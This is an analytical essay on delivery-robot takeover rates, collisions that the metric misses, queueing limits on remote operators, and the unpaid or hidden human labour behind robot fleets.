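Serve, which has more than 2,000 robots in the United States, announced in December 2026 that new software had cut supervisor interventions by a third overall in its early rollout and increased speed by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). The software replaces hand-written navigation rules with a single learned policy that uses lidar and cameras.

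Rojas doesn't say whether the cut is per hour, per kilometre or per delivery, and the unit matters. A robot that needs three interventions an hour at 4 km/h needs 0.75 per kilometre. If it speeds up to 6 km/h and still needs three an hour, the rate falls to 0.5 per kilometre, a one-third cut even though a supervisor helps just as often each hour. The speed increase applied only to difficult places, while the cut applied to all driving, so higher speed probably doesn't explain the whole cut.

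A faster robot also needs more room to stop, so Serve's figures would be much more informative if they included the number of collisions and near misses before and after the change. Streeter, Serve's head of safety, describes how the company's robots report an impact and how supervisors escalate it, so the company probably has the data.

### Collisions that the takeover rate misses

On September 12, 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. As he accelerated to get around it, the robot came to a full stop, its fail-safe response to a person close by, and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes Serve's explanation that a system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way had impeded him instead. Chaney said that his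 scooter had malfunctioned since the collision.

According to Rojas, Serve said the robot was not under remote control when the collision happened. If no operator took over, the driving that led to the collision would count as distance without human help. The case also shows the limits of a safety cost that counts only what the robot drives into, because such a cost might record the event as a good stop.

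A log that records only takeovers would hide both Chicago crashes. The first, by a Serve robot, happened when three sensors failed at once, and it would look like successful autonomous driving. The second would look like an intervention, because a remote operator chose to steer a Coco robot around a post and through the bus shelter, according to the company's statement in the article that GRASP Lab republished. Poor light had made the glass hard to detect.

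Coco added that its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that this was the first incident of its kind. One event in a million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7 per million. But the company chose the category after the crash, and counting only crashes through bus shelters leaves out every other type of collision. At Arizona State University, for instance, a Starship delivery robot abruptly changed direction and knocked over an employee, then reversed towards her while she was on the ground, according to a police report obtained by 404 Media.

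### How many robots one operator can help

The takeover rate determines how many robots an operator can help. If 20 robots each need 1.5 takeovers an hour, and a takeover lasts one minute on average, the operator is busy for 30 minutes of every hour.

Requests don't arrive evenly, so some robots have to wait. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the length of takeovers varies randomly, and a single operator handles them in order. If the operator is busy for a share b of the time and a takeover takes s minutes on average, the average wait is

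s × b / (1 − b).

With s = 1 and b = 0.5, the average wait is one minute.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait more than 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 20 seconds | 3% |
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute | 11% |
| 30 | 75% | 3 minutes | 35% |
| 36 | 90% | 9 minutes | 67% |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

The operator's idle half hour keeps the queue short. Going from 20 to 30 robots uses up some of that time and triples the wait. If takeovers lasted two minutes instead of one, an operator with 20 robots would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing. Two operators who jointly serve 40 robots each have as much work as one operator with 20, but the average wait drops from 60 to 20 seconds.

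Real waits are probably longer than the model predicts, because requests come in clusters. A sudden rainstorm or a closed street can stop several robots at once. A robot waiting three minutes for help may also block a wheelchair user for that long.

At Woowa, one operator watched two or three robots at launch, at least ten by April 2026, and now more than 20, according to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*. But far fewer than 20 are driving at any moment. The service runs 14 hours a day, so the fleet's 7,000 km a month is about 17 km per hour of service. If a robot averages 5 km/h while driving, only three or four are moving at a time. If each takeover covers 12 m, the fleet would need about 11 takeovers an hour, which one person can handle comfortably. A fleet of 20 robots that drove all day would need five or six times as many takeovers.

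An operator with 20 robots can free one that is stuck, but each robot has to brake for people by itself. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 90 m during a one-minute wait for an operator. Even an operator who is free sees each robot for only three minutes an hour if they divide their attention equally among 20 video feeds. The 2.2 m stopping distance in the delay budget applies only if the operator is already watching the right screen.

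### Work outside the control room

The number of robots per remote operator also leaves out people who help on the street. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes more than 120 hours of fieldwork in two Seoul districts with state-supported robot trials. Company workers in ordinary clothes followed the robots with phones and controllers, though the robots seemed to drive alone. The workers adjusted routes and speeds, fixed faults and drove the robots to their waiting places in the morning. During deliveries they hid in nearby buildings and came out only if a customer had trouble collecting the order.

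Cheon and Shin report in their earlier paper on walking with robots that one employee typically accompanied two to five robots in the busier district. Another employee moved the food from indoor to outdoor robots. The papers don't name the companies, so these findings may not apply to Woowa's service. But they show that a company could advertise many robots per remote operator while paying somebody to walk behind each small group.

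Shop staff took on work as well. Motorbike couriers come in to collect orders, but staff had to carry the robots' orders outside and load them. They also had to enter preparation times and confirm deliveries in a separate app, and split large orders between robots. If they were slow to open a robot's lid, the app kept beeping and then somebody called. One worker, alone at the counter, couldn't keep up with the alerts.

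A shop pays for this time, so it doesn't appear in a delivery company's accounts. If a fleet makes ten deliveries an hour and each takes two minutes of a shop worker's time, the shops supply 20 minutes of labour an hour, compared with 30 minutes for the remote operator in the example above. Kim Byung-oh told 전 that a robot service that creates new work for shop owners would not be a good one, and that Woowa is testing this before it extends robot delivery to restaurants.

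Pedestrians help keep the robots moving without being paid. Cheon and Shin found that people consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside and instead sounded a horn or asked to be let through. Rojas mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot, and one then escorted it with their arms around it. If a passer-by frees a robot before the operator answers, the log may show a short stop and no takeover. Engineers can add a reason code for help from bystanders and check a sample of stops on video to see how often this happens.
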